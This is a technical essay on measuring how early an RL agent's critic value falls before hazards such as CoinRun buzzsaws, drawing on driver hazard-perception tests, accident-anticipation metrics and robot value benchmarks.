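Engineers who study automated driving already calculate the end of the window for simple cases. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines the time to manoeuvre as the latest time at which a given manoeuvre, such as braking, still avoids the collision. The time to react is the largest of these values over a chosen set of manoeuvres, such as braking, steering and accelerating hard. If braking works for another 1.2 seconds and steering for another 1.8, the driver has 1.8 seconds left to react.

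These formulas need a model of how the vehicles will move. In a game, the tester can find the last avoidable moment by experiment. They save the complete state of the simulator at successive steps on the way to an accident, restore each saved state, and let a competent policy take over. Let $p_t$ be the share of these attempts, or branches, in which the policy escapes from the state at step t. If the tester requires a 95% success rate, the window ends at

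$$t_{\text{end}} = \max\{\,t : p_t \geq 0.95\,\}$$

Robotics researchers use the same method to produce training data. After a robot fails, *SimPT* (2026) restores the most advanced saved stage of the task and runs a programmed expert to finish the task from there. If the expert fails, *SimPT* restores an earlier stage. Working backwards also suits hazard testing, because the expert's first success marks the last moment when the hazard could be avoided, and earlier moments don't need testing. But a hazard test needs a saved state at every step, since a task stage could be longer than the hazard window.

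*MAGMA-GEN* (2026) also restores earlier states and tries alternatives. It draws the random disturbances once and uses the same ones in all the branches it compares. Otherwise, one branch might succeed only because an obstacle happened to move out of the way.

Here is how the method might work for a CoinRun buzzsaw, with invented numbers.

1. The tester records a run in which the character hits the blade at step 140, saving the state at every step from 100 onwards.
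2. They remove the buzzsaw, replay the same actions and compare the two sets of pictures. The pictures are identical up to step 111. At step 112, a sliver of the blade appears at the right-hand edge.
3. A sliver may be too little to identify. The tester collects many such pairs of pictures and trains a separate classifier to say which ones contain a buzzsaw. On new pairs, where guessing would be right half the time, it is right 58% of the time at the first sliver and 97% of the time two steps later. The window therefore opens at step 114.
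4. Working backwards from the collision, the tester runs 20 branches from each saved state. An escape means clearing the blade and landing safely, so a jump that ends in lava doesn't count. The policy never escapes from steps 136 to 139. It escapes 12 times out of 20 from step 135 and 19 times out of 20 from step 134. The window closes at step 134.

If the value falls at step 120, the response latency is 6 steps, and the lead time is 14 steps to the last moment when the agent could avoid the collision, or 20 to the collision itself. A fall at step 137 comes before the collision but too late to avoid it. If the value of an agent without memory falls at step 108, this buzzsaw can't be the cause, because the agent would have seen the same picture without it. Early clicks in a driver test can't be explained in a comparable way.

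Like the separate danger networks described earlier, the classifier in step 3 shows only what information the picture contains, which is enough here. The 95% figure is a convention. Because 20 branches give only a rough estimate of the success rate, the tester should run more branches near the end of the window.

The choice of competent policy matters more. A better player might still escape where that policy fails, so the true window may close later than the measured one. Trying several strong policies, or searching over sequences of actions, reduces this error. The tester should then use the same policies to mark every item. If the window depended on each agent's own skill, a clumsy agent would have an earlier deadline than a practised one for the same buzzsaw.

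Drivers being tested all watch the same film, but agents playing for themselves approach a buzzsaw at different speeds and jump at different moments. The tester can mark a separate window for each approach or show every agent's critic the same recording. A shared recording makes comparison easier, but its last few frames may be unfamiliar to a skilled agent, which would normally have jumped by then.

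### Overt hazards, covert hazards and advance warning

An overt hazard, such as a CoinRun buzzsaw, stays in view as it develops. A covert hazard is hidden for part or all of that time and may become visible only when the driver has to act. The cyclist behind the van is a covert hazard with a good cue, because an attentive driver has already seen the cyclist and can expect them to reappear.

Separating covert from overt hazards can change the result of a study. Sun and colleagues showed 60 taxi drivers 12 clips of each kind, after half of the drivers had gone at least 24 hours without sleep. Compared with the rested drivers, the sleepless ones were slower to click on covert hazards after first looking at them, but faster on overt ones. A single average would have partly hidden these opposite effects, so a tester should also report results for the two kinds separately when testing agents.

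A covert hazard is a fair test item only if the agent can use the cue. When a CoinRun character jumps so high over a lava pit that the ground goes out of view, an agent with memory could still take the lava into account. The agents described earlier have no memory, so if their value estimate doesn't fall at the top of the jump, they may lack the information.

Some overt hazards also give no useful warning. Suppose a buzzsaw stands at the foot of a tall cliff and enters the picture only after the character has stepped off, when no action can prevent a collision. There would be no window between the buzzsaw becoming detectable and becoming unavoidable, so even a perfect critic couldn't show early recognition of it. The critic might give a low value to every cliff edge of this kind, but that would be a prediction based on the surroundings.

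*Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), a study of driving agents, may show the same limit. Tetteh and Fleming gave the agents an extra danger signal during training, using a vision-language model, a network that can measure how well a picture matches a description. The model compared each camera picture with descriptions of safe driving and of imminent crashes, and a high average danger score increased the weight of the penalty for unsafe driving. They then tested the agents on unfamiliar roads in MetaDrive, a traffic simulator, and counted an episode as a catastrophe if its safety cost was more than four times the permitted budget.

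On the medium roads, the catastrophe rate was 26% with the danger signal and 41% with a standard safety method. Tetteh and Fleming attribute the difference to merging traffic, which is visible for several steps before a collision. The rate was 35% with the signal and 30% without it on the easy roads, and 31% and 33% on the hard roads, but neither difference was statistically clear. They explain that on the easy roads the front camera rarely showed a collision coming until impact. They describe hazards on the hard roads as sudden or hidden from view, but attribute much of the failure there to unstable adjustment of the penalty during training.

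This explanation is plausible, but Tetteh and Fleming didn't measure how much warning each type of road gave. The roads also differed in traffic and layout, and the comparison concerns a training method rather than falls in a value estimate. A stronger reason to check for advance warning is that a critic can't respond to information it never receives. A tester should therefore measure every hazard window before scoring any agent, and exclude items with no usable warning from the test of anticipation. Those items can still count towards the agent's overall accident rate.

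### Items where the value should stay level

A test of only hazards can't distinguish a critic that recognises hazards from one whose value estimate falls at anything unusual. For the same reason, some driver tests include clips in which the right response is to do nothing. Grayson and Sexton describe one from the Australian state of Victoria in which people touch the screen when they would start a manoeuvre, and sometimes the correct answer is not to touch it.

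Other clips show a situation that resembles a hazard but never becomes one. Castro, Padilla and colleagues (2014) included "quasi-hazardous" situations alongside hazardous ones in *Development and validation of the Spanish hazard perception test*. In such items, a conflict seems possible but the driver never has to change speed or direction.

For an agent, the simplest item with no hazard is the same stretch of level without the buzzsaw. If the value falls just as far there, the buzzsaw didn't cause the fall. A lookalike is harder to design. A tester could make a buzzsaw harmless without changing its appearance, but the critic couldn't distinguish it from a deadly one, so a fall in value would be reasonable given its training.

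A fair lookalike has to differ from the hazard in some way the agent can see. One option is a real buzzsaw on a high ledge that the character can't reach. Its position makes it harmless, so a fall in the value estimate suggests that the critic responds to the sight of a blade regardless of where it is. Another option is a harmless round object of about the same size and colour. With either, the tester should run the agent through the scene many times with and without the lookalike. If the agent dies more often when the lookalike is present, perhaps because it jumps unnecessarily and lands badly, a lower value is correct and the lookalike isn't harmless for that agent.

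### Keeping the items unfamiliar

People who retake a driving test may remember the clips, and they may improve with practice even without seeing the answers. In one study that Raftery and Wundersitz describe, an untrained group responded a median of 0.12 seconds faster on a second test an hour later. Licensing authorities can reduce the problem by drawing each test at random from a large pool of items or by preparing several versions.

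Researchers who test the same people twice often use alternate forms, which are versions of the test with different clips. Mieran, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers' hazard perception*, tested medicinal cannabis users with and without their medication. They used two forms of 30 clips each, and about half of the participants took each form first. Half of the 60 clips came from an established test whose designers had kept 30 of their original 57 clips.

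Versions of a test that look equivalent may not give the same results. Grayson and Sexton report on four tests that designers had matched for locations, types of event and road users. Experienced drivers scored between 6 and 10 points higher than inexperienced ones on three of them, but 1.4 points lower on the fourth. That difference could easily have been chance, but some clips that had worked well in the other tests also failed to separate the groups in this one, and nobody found an obvious explanation.

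An agent doesn't learn from the test if the tester stops updating its network, but it may have memorised levels during training. An agent that has died at the same buzzsaw hundreds of times may have learned to give a low value to that particular background, even if it couldn't recognise a buzzsaw anywhere else. The tester should therefore set aside a range of level seeds before training begins and build every test item from them. They should also check that these seeds produce new levels, because some evaluation software reuses training scenes under different seed numbers.

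The tester can overfit as well. If they try ten definitions of a fall in value and keep the one that gives the best result, that definition may suit only the items they tried it on. Alternate forms help here too, because the tester can settle the scoring rule on one form and then use the other once, for the result they report. If they later want to change the rule, they can easily make a third form with a level generator.

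## Measuring how early the value falls

Once each hazard window has a start and an end, the tester can score how early in the window the agent's value estimate falls. Designers of driver tests have scored clicks in several ways, and the scoring method affects who appears to perceive hazards well. The same problems arise when the tester scores a fall in value instead of a click.

### How driver tests score a click

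The simplest score is the average response latency. It uses the exact response times, but a missed hazard has no latency to average. Lim's (2017) thesis on British and Malaysian drivers, *Cross-cultural effects on drivers' hazard perception*, left missed hazards out of the response times and separately reported the share of hazards detected. Without the detection rate, a driver who clicks quickly at five obvious hazards and misses five subtle ones can look better than a driver who clicks at all ten.

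Britain's points system handles misses simply, because each one earns zero. Its five segments are coarse, though. If a window lasts 30 steps, each segment covers six of them. Responses five steps apart can earn the same points, while a delay of one step across a boundary costs a full point. When Helman and colleagues tested the computer-generated clips, they based the score on how much of the hazard's development remained when the person pressed the button. The simplest formula of this kind is

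$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{t_{\text{end}} - t}{t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{start}}}$$

where t is the time of the response. A response as the window opens scores 100, and a response halfway through scores 50.

Early clicks are harder to score, because the driver may have spotted the hazard sooner than the experts expected. Raftery and Wundersitz point out that drivers are unlikely to know that their first click didn't count, so they may not click again. In a study their review describes, Crundall and colleagues (2021) counted the first click inside the window when drivers clicked repeatedly. Researchers who checked whether early clicks had affected the results of particular tests found that they had not. Another option is to record only one response per hazard, which also stops people from cheating by clicking continuously.

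Some tests record where the person sees a hazard as well as when they respond. In one version, the clip stops when the person clicks, and they then point to the hazard. In another, they touch the hazard while the clip is running, which records both at once. The location reveals when someone was responding to something harmless. Raftery and Wundersitz report the counterargument that location adds little when comparing novices with experienced drivers, because both groups can find the hazard and differ mainly in speed. A value estimate doesn't include a location, so the tester has to find out what caused a fall in some other way.

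### Noticing a hazard and being willing to call it one

Even when a driver clicks on the right object, the timing depends on their response threshold, so a late click doesn't always mean they noticed the hazard late.

Raftery and Wundersitz cite several studies in which people who rated a clip as less risky also responded more slowly. Experienced drivers tended to rate clips as more hazardous than novices did, so they may respond faster partly because they are more willing to call something a hazard.

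Lim found stronger evidence by tracking drivers' eyes. The experiment compared 98 drivers from Britain, which had about 3 road deaths a year per 100,000 people, and Malaysia, which had about 24. The drivers watched 40 clips, half from each country, and clicked a mouse when they saw a hazard developing. The Malaysian drivers responded later and to fewer hazards. The usual interpretation is that they were worse at perceiving hazards.

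However, the Malaysian drivers first looked at the hazards about as soon as the British drivers did. Across both groups, drivers had looked at 96.5% of the hazards they failed to identify. The Malaysian drivers also made fewer extra clicks for each correct one, as you'd expect if they needed to see more danger before clicking. Lim suggests that driving on more hazardous roads had raised their threshold.

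This explanation is probably incomplete. People can look at something without registering it, as Lim acknowledges. The Malaysian drivers were also less accurate in a later hazard prediction test with the same clips, where the threshold shouldn't matter. Their slow clicks may have come from both a higher threshold and weaker prediction, and we can't tell from latency alone how much each contributed.

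### Separating sensitivity from threshold

Signal detection theory is a standard way to separate the two. It requires a hit rate H, the share of hazards that get a response, and a false-alarm rate F, the share of hazard-free clips that get one. From these, researchers calculate sensitivity, d′, and threshold, c:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.02) is about −2. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling hazards from harmless scenes, and a higher c means they need more evidence before they respond.

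Suppose a cautious driver responds to 84% of hazards and 16% of harmless scenes, while a bold driver responds to 50% and 2%. The cautious driver catches many more hazards, but both have a d′ of about 2. They differ only in threshold, which is about 0 for the cautious driver and 1 for the bold one. These formulas assume that the evidence for danger is normally distributed across scenes, with the same spread for hazards as for harmless scenes.

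Researchers have found differences in both sensitivity and threshold between drivers. In *What happens when drivers face hazards on the road?*, Ventsislavova, Gugliotta and colleagues gave 143 drivers a multiple-choice test and found that sensitivity differed between learners, novices and experienced drivers. Lim cites work by Wallis and Horswill (2007) that points to a difference in threshold between novices and experienced drivers. A test with no harmless scenes can't distinguish these explanations because it gives no false-alarm rate, so a test for agents needs the hazard-free stretches and lookalikes described earlier.

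### From a value trace to a latency

A value estimate changes at every step, so the tester needs a rule for deciding which change counts as the response. Suppose the first usable cue of a buzzsaw appears at step 100, and the agent's last chance to escape is at step 130. The value estimate averages 0.93 in the 20 steps before the cue. It rises to 0.94 at step 107, then falls to 0.92 at step 109, 0.90 at step 110, 0.87 at step 111 and 0.84 at step 112, and keeps falling until the collision.

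With a fixed threshold of 0.85, the response comes at step 112, the first step where the value is below the threshold. The response latency is 12 steps, and the lead time to the last moment of escape is 18 steps. Two other rules place the response at different steps in the same trace.

| Rule | Step of response | Latency | Lead time to last escape | Points out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value below 0.85 | 112 | 12 | 18 | 3 |
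| Value more than 0.05 below the agent's own baseline | 111 | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Start of the largest decline | 107 | 7 | 23 | 4 |

A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but values can fall below it for ordinary reasons. In CoinRun, discounting alone keeps the value of a perfectly safe character below 0.85 near the start of a long level, so a threshold of 0.85 would record a response to the buzzsaw before it had appeared.

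Measuring the fall from the agent's own recent average value solves this problem. The baseline period has to end before the hazard window opens, or the start of the fall will lower the baseline and make the fall look smaller. It's also sensible to require the value to stay low for, say, three steps in a row, so that a brief dip doesn't count. The tester can then record the first of those steps as the time of the response.

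A fixed threshold can still miss a skilled agent's response. If only a fall of at least 0.05 counts, an agent whose value should dip by just 0.005 will never be recorded as responding, however early its critic detects the blade. The tester can reduce this problem by setting each agent's threshold so that all agents produce false alarms on the same share of hazard-free stretches. A small fall would then count for an agent whose value is very steady, though a dip too small to distinguish from ordinary variation would still go undetected.

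Looking for the start of the largest decline avoids having to choose a level. It also records when the value began to fall instead of when it had fallen far enough to count, which is why the latency here is five steps shorter. But the tester can find the largest decline only after seeing the whole trace, so this rule can't provide a live warning. Nearly every trace also has a largest decline, even when nothing dangerous is present. In a fatal run, the largest decline may be the drop just before contact, and the rule would then miss a smaller but useful early response.

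### How a gloomy critic gets perfect lead times

The value from a critic that always outputs 0.5, whatever is in the picture, would already be below a fixed threshold of 0.85 when each hazard window opens. The tester would record a latency of zero, a lead time of 30 steps and five points out of five for every buzzsaw, although the critic doesn't respond to buzzsaws.

Measuring falls from the baseline exposes this critic, because its value never falls. It doesn't expose a critic whose value jumps around. Suppose that, at every step, there is a 5% chance that the value dips far enough to count, regardless of the scene. The chance of at least one such dip in a 30-step window is

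$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

This critic would appear to recognise 79% of hazards. Its average latency for those hazards would be about 11 steps, slightly better than the 12 steps that the fixed threshold gave in the worked example.

Testing both critics on hazard-free stretches of the same length shows that their low values are not responses to hazards. The pessimistic critic's value is low on all of these stretches, and the erratic critic's value dips on 79% of them, exactly as often as it does with hazards. A latency is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the false-alarm rate, using the same response rule for both.

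The false-alarm rate also needs a clear unit. The erratic critic has a rate of 5% per step and 79% per window. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) shows the same effect in real data, with a model that predicts when a driver will take over from an automated driving system. The threshold was meant to give false alarms in 5% of short intervals. It gave them in 5.3% of those intervals but 10.0% of the longer windows, and neither figure is a rate per hour of driving.

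The hourly rate of false alarms is probably the most useful measure for people who have to live with an alarm. *BATON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when control passes between a driver and an automated system, sets the threshold to allow a fixed number of false alarms per driving hour. At one false alarm an hour, the models it reports on caught between 0% and 28.1% of the events. A game tester could similarly report false alarms per thousand hazard-free steps.

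### Why lead times need the misses

Another weakness of average lead time is that it usually covers only the hazards the agent responded to. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) compares three sizes of a model that watches traffic video and predicts collisions. The largest model warned early of 91.3% of collisions, with an average lead time of 1.31 seconds. The smallest warned early of only 85.5%, but its average lead time was longer, at 1.46 seconds.

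The paper explains this as a selection effect. The smallest model detected mainly the obvious collisions, which tend to develop slowly. The largest also detected collisions that gave very little warning, and these lowered its average lead time. Someone who chose a model by that average would pick the one that missed the most collisions.

A better measure is the share of all hazards recognised by a given deadline, counting misses as failures. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, the model detected 102 of 308 takeovers at a threshold that gave false alarms in 2.3% of windows. The median lead time for those 102 was 1 second, but the model gave at least a second's warning for only 61 of all 308 takeovers, or 19.8%.

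For a CoinRun agent, the tester could report the share of buzzsaws for which the value fell at least 0, 5, 10 and 20 steps before the last moment the agent could escape. The tester then doesn't have to invent a latency for buzzsaws where the value never fell. These figures also show whether a good average comes from consistently early responses or from a few very early ones.

### How researchers score accident warnings

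Researchers who build systems to predict crashes from dashcam video face the same trade-off. Their models output a risk score for each frame, so a rise in risk plays the part of a fall in value. *VAGNet* (2026) gives the usual definitions. A frame counts as a warning if its score exceeds a threshold, and the time to accident runs from the first such frame to the start of the accident. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the model detects:

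$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Here TP is the number of correct warnings, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Lowering the threshold generally increases recall and lengthens the time to accident, but also produces more false alarms.

Papers calculate the mean time to accident differently, so their figures may not be comparable. *VAGNet* counts from the first frame above the threshold, which would give a near-perfect result to a model that is always above it. *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (Hicsonmez, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that counts only from the first significant peak after signs of the accident become visible, so a model cannot gain lead time from earlier alarms.

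Time to accident doesn't penalise early false alarms. Hicsonmez and colleagues show three risk curves with the same time to accident and almost the same accuracy. One gives false alarms long before the danger appears, and another hardly rises as the accident approaches. The standard measures miss these differences because they sample only short periods near the first visible sign of danger and near the crash.

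They propose a Separation Score, which uses the average risk before the first visible sign, $s_{\text{pre}}$, and the average risk from then until the accident, $s_{\text{post}}$:

$$s = \frac{1 - s_{\text{pre}} + s_{\text{post}}}{2}$$

A perfect score is 1. A model whose risk never changes scores exactly 0.5, whether that risk is high or low, because the two averages cancel.

The score would work less well for a skilled agent's value estimate. If you define risk as 1 minus the value, a correct dip from 0.95 to 0.945 gives a score of 0.5025, almost the same as no response. The score also averages over the whole period after the first sign, so a strong late rise can score the same as a weak early one. It can therefore complement a latency measure but not replace it.

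When the false-alarm rate is capped, predicting a crash early is much harder than detecting it at impact. Hicsonmez and colleagues allowed a false-positive rate of at most 0.1 on a set of 800 test videos. Their model's mean time to accident was 1.125 seconds, compared with 0.864 for the best previous method. Its accuracy, measured as the area under a curve of hits against false alarms, was 0.887 at the moment of impact but only 0.201 at 1.5 seconds before it. The previous method scored slightly higher at 1.5 seconds, with 0.214, despite its shorter mean time to accident.

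The trade-off is clear in *PaSBench-Video* (2026), a benchmark in which general-purpose AI models watch video as it plays and warn of danger. On 481 videos containing a risk, the models that warned most readily missed fewer risks, but mostly because they warned too early, before the risk was visible. Their share of properly timed warnings didn't rise as much as their share of missed risks fell.

For most models, valid first warnings left a median of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to act. The medians for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were above 3 seconds, but according to the paper, this is probably because they warned so often that some warnings happened to fall early in a long window. Some well-timed warnings also named the wrong source of danger, a mistake that clicking on the hazard's location is meant to catch.

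### Setting the requirements first

A tester can avoid some of these problems by deciding what counts as a useful warning before choosing the threshold. Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues (2026) did this in *DUGM-R* for a small wheeled robot that moves among pedestrians. They trained the robot's ordinary policy, froze it, and recorded 50,000 simulated episodes. They then used these episodes to train a separate network to estimate the risk of a collision within the next 40 steps, or about 4 seconds. When the risk score crosses a threshold, a recovery policy takes over.

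On validation episodes, they considered only thresholds with a recall of at least 90%, a false-positive rate of at most 25%, and an average warning of at least 0.5 seconds. Among those, they preferred thresholds with fewer false interventions. This gave a threshold of 0.634, with a recall of 90.0% and a false-positive rate of 1.14%.

Recall ended up exactly at the minimum allowed because the threshold was chosen to minimise false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so a procedure that minimises false alarms will keep raising it until recall falls to that minimum. A tester who sets a minimum recall of 90% should therefore expect to miss about one hazard in ten.

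The warning requirement is also weak because it sets only an average of 0.5 seconds, so some warnings can come much later. Whether half a second is enough depends on the robot. This one travels at up to 0.22 metres per second, so it would cover at most 11 centimetres in that time, while a car at motorway speed would cover about 15 metres. For agents, a requirement set relative to the last moment at which the agent can still escape would be safer than a fixed number of seconds.

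Feng and colleagues use a lower threshold, 0.317, for handing control back to the ordinary policy. This stops the robot from switching back and forth when the risk hovers around 0.634. A tester can also use two thresholds to avoid counting a single fall in value as several responses when the value fluctuates.

They treat the risk score as uncalibrated, so a score of 0.634 doesn't mean a 63.4% chance of a collision. The score's threshold can be interpreted only by the recall, false alarms and warning time it produces.

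### Locating failures in robot videos

The largest test of whether values fall at the right time comes from robotics. Liu and colleagues built the RoboValue benchmark from 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 in simulation and 20 in the real world. Its test set contains 2,792 recordings of robots that people controlled with virtual-reality controllers, deliberately producing mistakes as well as successes. After an error, the robot sometimes carries on without correcting it, sometimes corrects it, and sometimes tries to correct it but fails.

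The value models tested are outside evaluators. They estimate how well the task is going from the robot's camera images and the instruction, but they don't choose actions. The results show how well value estimates can follow events on video, but they provide no direct evidence about an agent's own critic.

To measure timing, Liu and colleagues take five value estimates per second and look for the largest decline. A filter ignores reversals smaller than a fifth of the biggest drop in the trajectory, so that a small wobble doesn't split one long decline into several. The peak before the largest remaining decline is the model's estimate of when the failure began, $\hat{t}$. If the failure really began at $t_{\text{fail}}$ and the trajectory lasts T seconds, the localisation error is

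$$\text{error} = \frac{|\hat{t} - t_{\text{fail}}|}{T}$$

If the value never declines, the model gets the largest possible error for that trajectory, which is the distance from the failure to the farther end of the trajectory. The benchmark applies this measure only to trajectories with a single failure, either left alone or successfully corrected, so that there is only one correct point for the decline.

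The table gives results for some of the leading models under standard conditions. The final column shows how often the value trended downward during the initial failure in trajectories where the robot never corrected its error.

| Model | Localisation error (lower is better) | Scores a success above a failure | Value declines during the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 25.5% | 90.0% | 54.7% |
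| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29.7% | 90.4% | 53.9% |
| RoboMeter-4B | 29.8% | 81.3% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 34.8% | 88.6% | 56.8% |
| RoboFAC-7B | 35.7% | 72.6% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35.9% | 88.1% | 53.9% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0-4B, with one demonstration | 26.2% | 87.2% | 55.1% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B, with one demonstration | 28.4% | 86.4% | 70.0% |

These localisation errors are large. In a 40-second trajectory, Flora's average error would be about 10 seconds. If failures were spread evenly across the trajectory, always guessing the midpoint would give an average error of 25% of its length, slightly better than every model in the table. The real failures may not be spread evenly, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the start of the largest decline is a poor guide to when the failure happened.

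Most of these models judge the final result well. GPT-6.1 Sol gave successful attempts higher final scores than failed ones 90.4% of the time, and its values in successful trajectories had a correlation of 0.985 with the order of progress. But checking only the outcomes would not have revealed that its value declined during just 53.9% of the uncorrected failures, when a random trend would decline in about half of them.

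One trajectory shows how the scoring rule can contribute to the error. RoboFAC's value fell near the start of the failure, but it had a larger fall earlier, while the robot was working normally. The rule selected the earlier fall, which gave an error of 45.0%. On the same trajectory, the error was 9.9% for RoboMeter and 2.5% for Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B.

Under a hazard window, RoboFAC would have received credit for the well-timed fall in value. But the larger fall before it, during normal work, would still be a false alarm, so the tester should report both.

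For hazard tests, the localisation error needs two changes. It counts a fall in value three seconds early as equal to one three seconds late, although only the early fall leaves time to act, so the tester should keep the sign of the difference. The tester should also measure from the start of the hazard window instead of the start of the failure. The window starts at the first usable cue, which may come well before anything goes wrong.

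### A critic that responded late

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to solve mathematical problems, with a reward that depended on whether the final answer was right. The model's own critic gives a value after every token (a word or part of a word), so a written solution has a value trace much like that of a CoinRun level.

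At the end of a solution, the value was a good guide to whether the answer was correct. On 100 very hard problems, the critic had the lowest calibration error of the 15 models and variants compared, at 0.061, so its confidence was close to the actual rate of correct answers. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one about 88% of the time.

Within a solution, though, the value fell late. It fell when the model ran into a contradiction, or resorted to guessing or trying every possibility, rather than at the earlier step where the model made the mistake that led to the contradiction. Wu and colleagues report this from preliminary experiments and illustrate it with sample solutions, so it isn't clear how often it happens or how long the delay usually is.

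The critic's value probably falls late because a contradiction is much easier to detect than the faulty step behind it, just as a buzzsaw one step away is easier to detect than a sliver of blade at the edge of the picture. The critic learns to predict the final result, not whether the current step is correct, but this can't fully explain the delay. A mistake that ruins the final answer also lowers the chance of success, so an ideal critic's value would fall as soon as the mistake appeared, unless the model usually caught and corrected such mistakes. A latency test could measure the delay by counting the tokens from the faulty step until the value falls.

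## Comparing weaker and stronger agents

The known-groups comparison became the usual first check on driver tests mainly because it is quick. Linking scores to later crashes takes thousands of drivers and, as Helman and colleagues note, typically at least six to twelve months. Comparing learners with people who have driven for years needs far fewer drivers and much less time. The comparison uses experience as a proxy for safety because new drivers crash more often.

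### Where experienced drivers did better

Helman and colleagues made this comparison with Britain's computer-generated clips. They showed 18 hazards to 73 learners and to 105 drivers who had held a licence for at least ten years. The experienced drivers averaged 55.6 out of 100 and the learners 48.3. The experienced drivers responded to 86% of the hazards within the window and the learners to 84%, so most of the difference in scores came from when they responded.

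The learners did better on two of the 18 hazards. The larger gap was 44.6 to 31.8, on a clip with several unusual things in the scene. Helman and colleagues speculate that learners recognised the combination from training materials. Nearly all British learners now practise for the test, while many older drivers never had to. This might also explain an earlier study they cite, in which experienced motorcyclists responded later than novices unless they had taken advanced training.

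In *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, Wu, Sun and Gu (2021) compared 54 novices with 47 experienced drivers. The drivers said what the hazard was, where it was and what would happen next, scoring up to six points per clip. Novices averaged 3.44 and experienced drivers 4.65. This test separated the two groups much more clearly than a reaction-time test of the same people did.

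In *Adapting hazard perception testing to the Czech driving context* (2026), Ventsislavova, Sucha and colleagues reported results for 225 drivers randomly assigned to a hazard perception test (119 people) or a hazard prediction test (106). Experienced drivers did better than novices on both. On the perception test, experienced drivers averaged 3.01 out of 5 for speed and novices 2.10. Both groups made about two extra clicks a minute, so the experienced drivers didn't get their advantage by clicking more freely. On the prediction test, experienced drivers chose the right outcome for 78% of clips and novices for 48%, although the paper's joint analysis of the two tests gives the experienced group 73%.

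Drivers who had been in a collision were slower on the perception test, scoring 2.23 compared with 2.70, but the two groups scored almost the same on the prediction test, at 65% and 64%. Ventsislavova and colleagues suggest that the collision-involved drivers understood what was about to happen but decided too late that they needed to act. That explanation fits the results, but only 34 people in the prediction group had been in a collision, and the study counted collisions that were someone else's fault. Still, tests that separate novices from experts equally well may differ in how well they identify people who crash.

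### Where experience made no difference

Two earlier studies used the same hazards in both kinds of test and got conflicting results. *A comparison of hazard perception and hazard prediction tests* (Ventsislavova, Crundall and colleagues, 2019) reported that experience made no difference to speed or accuracy when 148 drivers from China, Spain and the UK clicked at hazards in 30 clips. Even on British clips, British novices responded to 87.2% of hazards and experienced British drivers to 85.0%. Nationality did matter, as Chinese drivers responded to 70.1% of all hazards and British drivers to 85.4%. When new groups took a prediction test made from the same clips, experienced drivers did better than novices and nationality no longer mattered.

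Crundall, Van Loon and colleagues (2021), in *A novel driving assessment combining hazard perception, hazard prediction and theory questions*, gave ten computer-animated hazards to 60 learners and 60 experienced drivers. Both formats separated the groups, and Raftery and Wundersitz note a larger effect for response time. They suspect that the 2019 perception test wasn't valid, since nobody had checked it beforehand. The clicking task may have been invalid, but the clips must have contained usable cues, because experienced drivers made better predictions from them.

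The scoring window is another possible cause. In the 2019 test it opened when, for example, a pedestrian stepped off the pavement, so a driver who clicked while the pedestrian was still approaching the kerb scored nothing. But if experienced drivers had often clicked early, they should have made more clicks outside the window than novices, and overall they didn't.

The choice of clips probably explains some of the disagreement. The Czech team tried 31 clips on 40 drivers and used the differences between novices and experienced drivers to help choose the final 18 for each test. The main study then used people who had never taken such a test, so its result isn't circular. But it shows only that researchers can find clips that separate the groups, not that an ordinary clip will. The same limit applies if a tester keeps only the buzzsaws where a strong agent's value fell early.

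Ventsislavova and Crundall, in *The hazard prediction test*, list several failures besides the 2019 result, including Sagberg and Bjørnskau (2006) in Norway and Underwood, Ngai and Underwood (2013) in the UK. They found it hard to say why some tests work and others don't, because the designs vary so much. In one failed test, from Singapore, the clips apparently lacked the cues that experienced drivers use.

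*Some hazards are more attractive than others* (Crundall, Chapman and colleagues, 2012) suggests that only certain kinds of hazard separate safe from unsafe drivers. *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers* (Crundall, 2016) found an advantage for experienced drivers in all three prediction experiments. The advantage was clearer for hazards that emerged from behind something, such as a parked truck, than for hazards indicated by another road user's behaviour.

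*Road user hazard perception tests* (Moran, Bennett and Prabhakharan) reviewed 49 studies and found that every method, from still pictures to real drives, could separate groups on at least one measure. This standard is lenient because a study with four measures has four chances to meet it.

### What else separates the groups

Researchers also disagree about who counts as experienced.

| Study | Less experienced group | More experienced group | Mean ages |
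|---|---|---|---|
| Helman and colleagues | Learners | Licence for 10 years or more | 23 and 42 |
| Ventsislavova and colleagues, Czech perception test | Learners, or licence for up to a year | Licence for 3 years and 2,000 km in the past two years | 18 and 40 |
| Wu and colleagues | Under 2 years of driving | 3 years of driving or more | 22 and 32 |
| Ventsislavova and colleagues, three countries | Mostly learners and drivers in their first year | Licence for 1 year and 600 miles in the past year | 21 and 30 |
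| Ventsislavova and Crundall | Learners, or licence for under a year | Licence for 1 year or more | 19.5 and 21.5 |

A loose definition makes a null result more likely, because the two groups may hardly differ in skill. But it can't fully explain the 2019 result, because the experienced Spanish drivers in that study had held their licences for 17 years on average.

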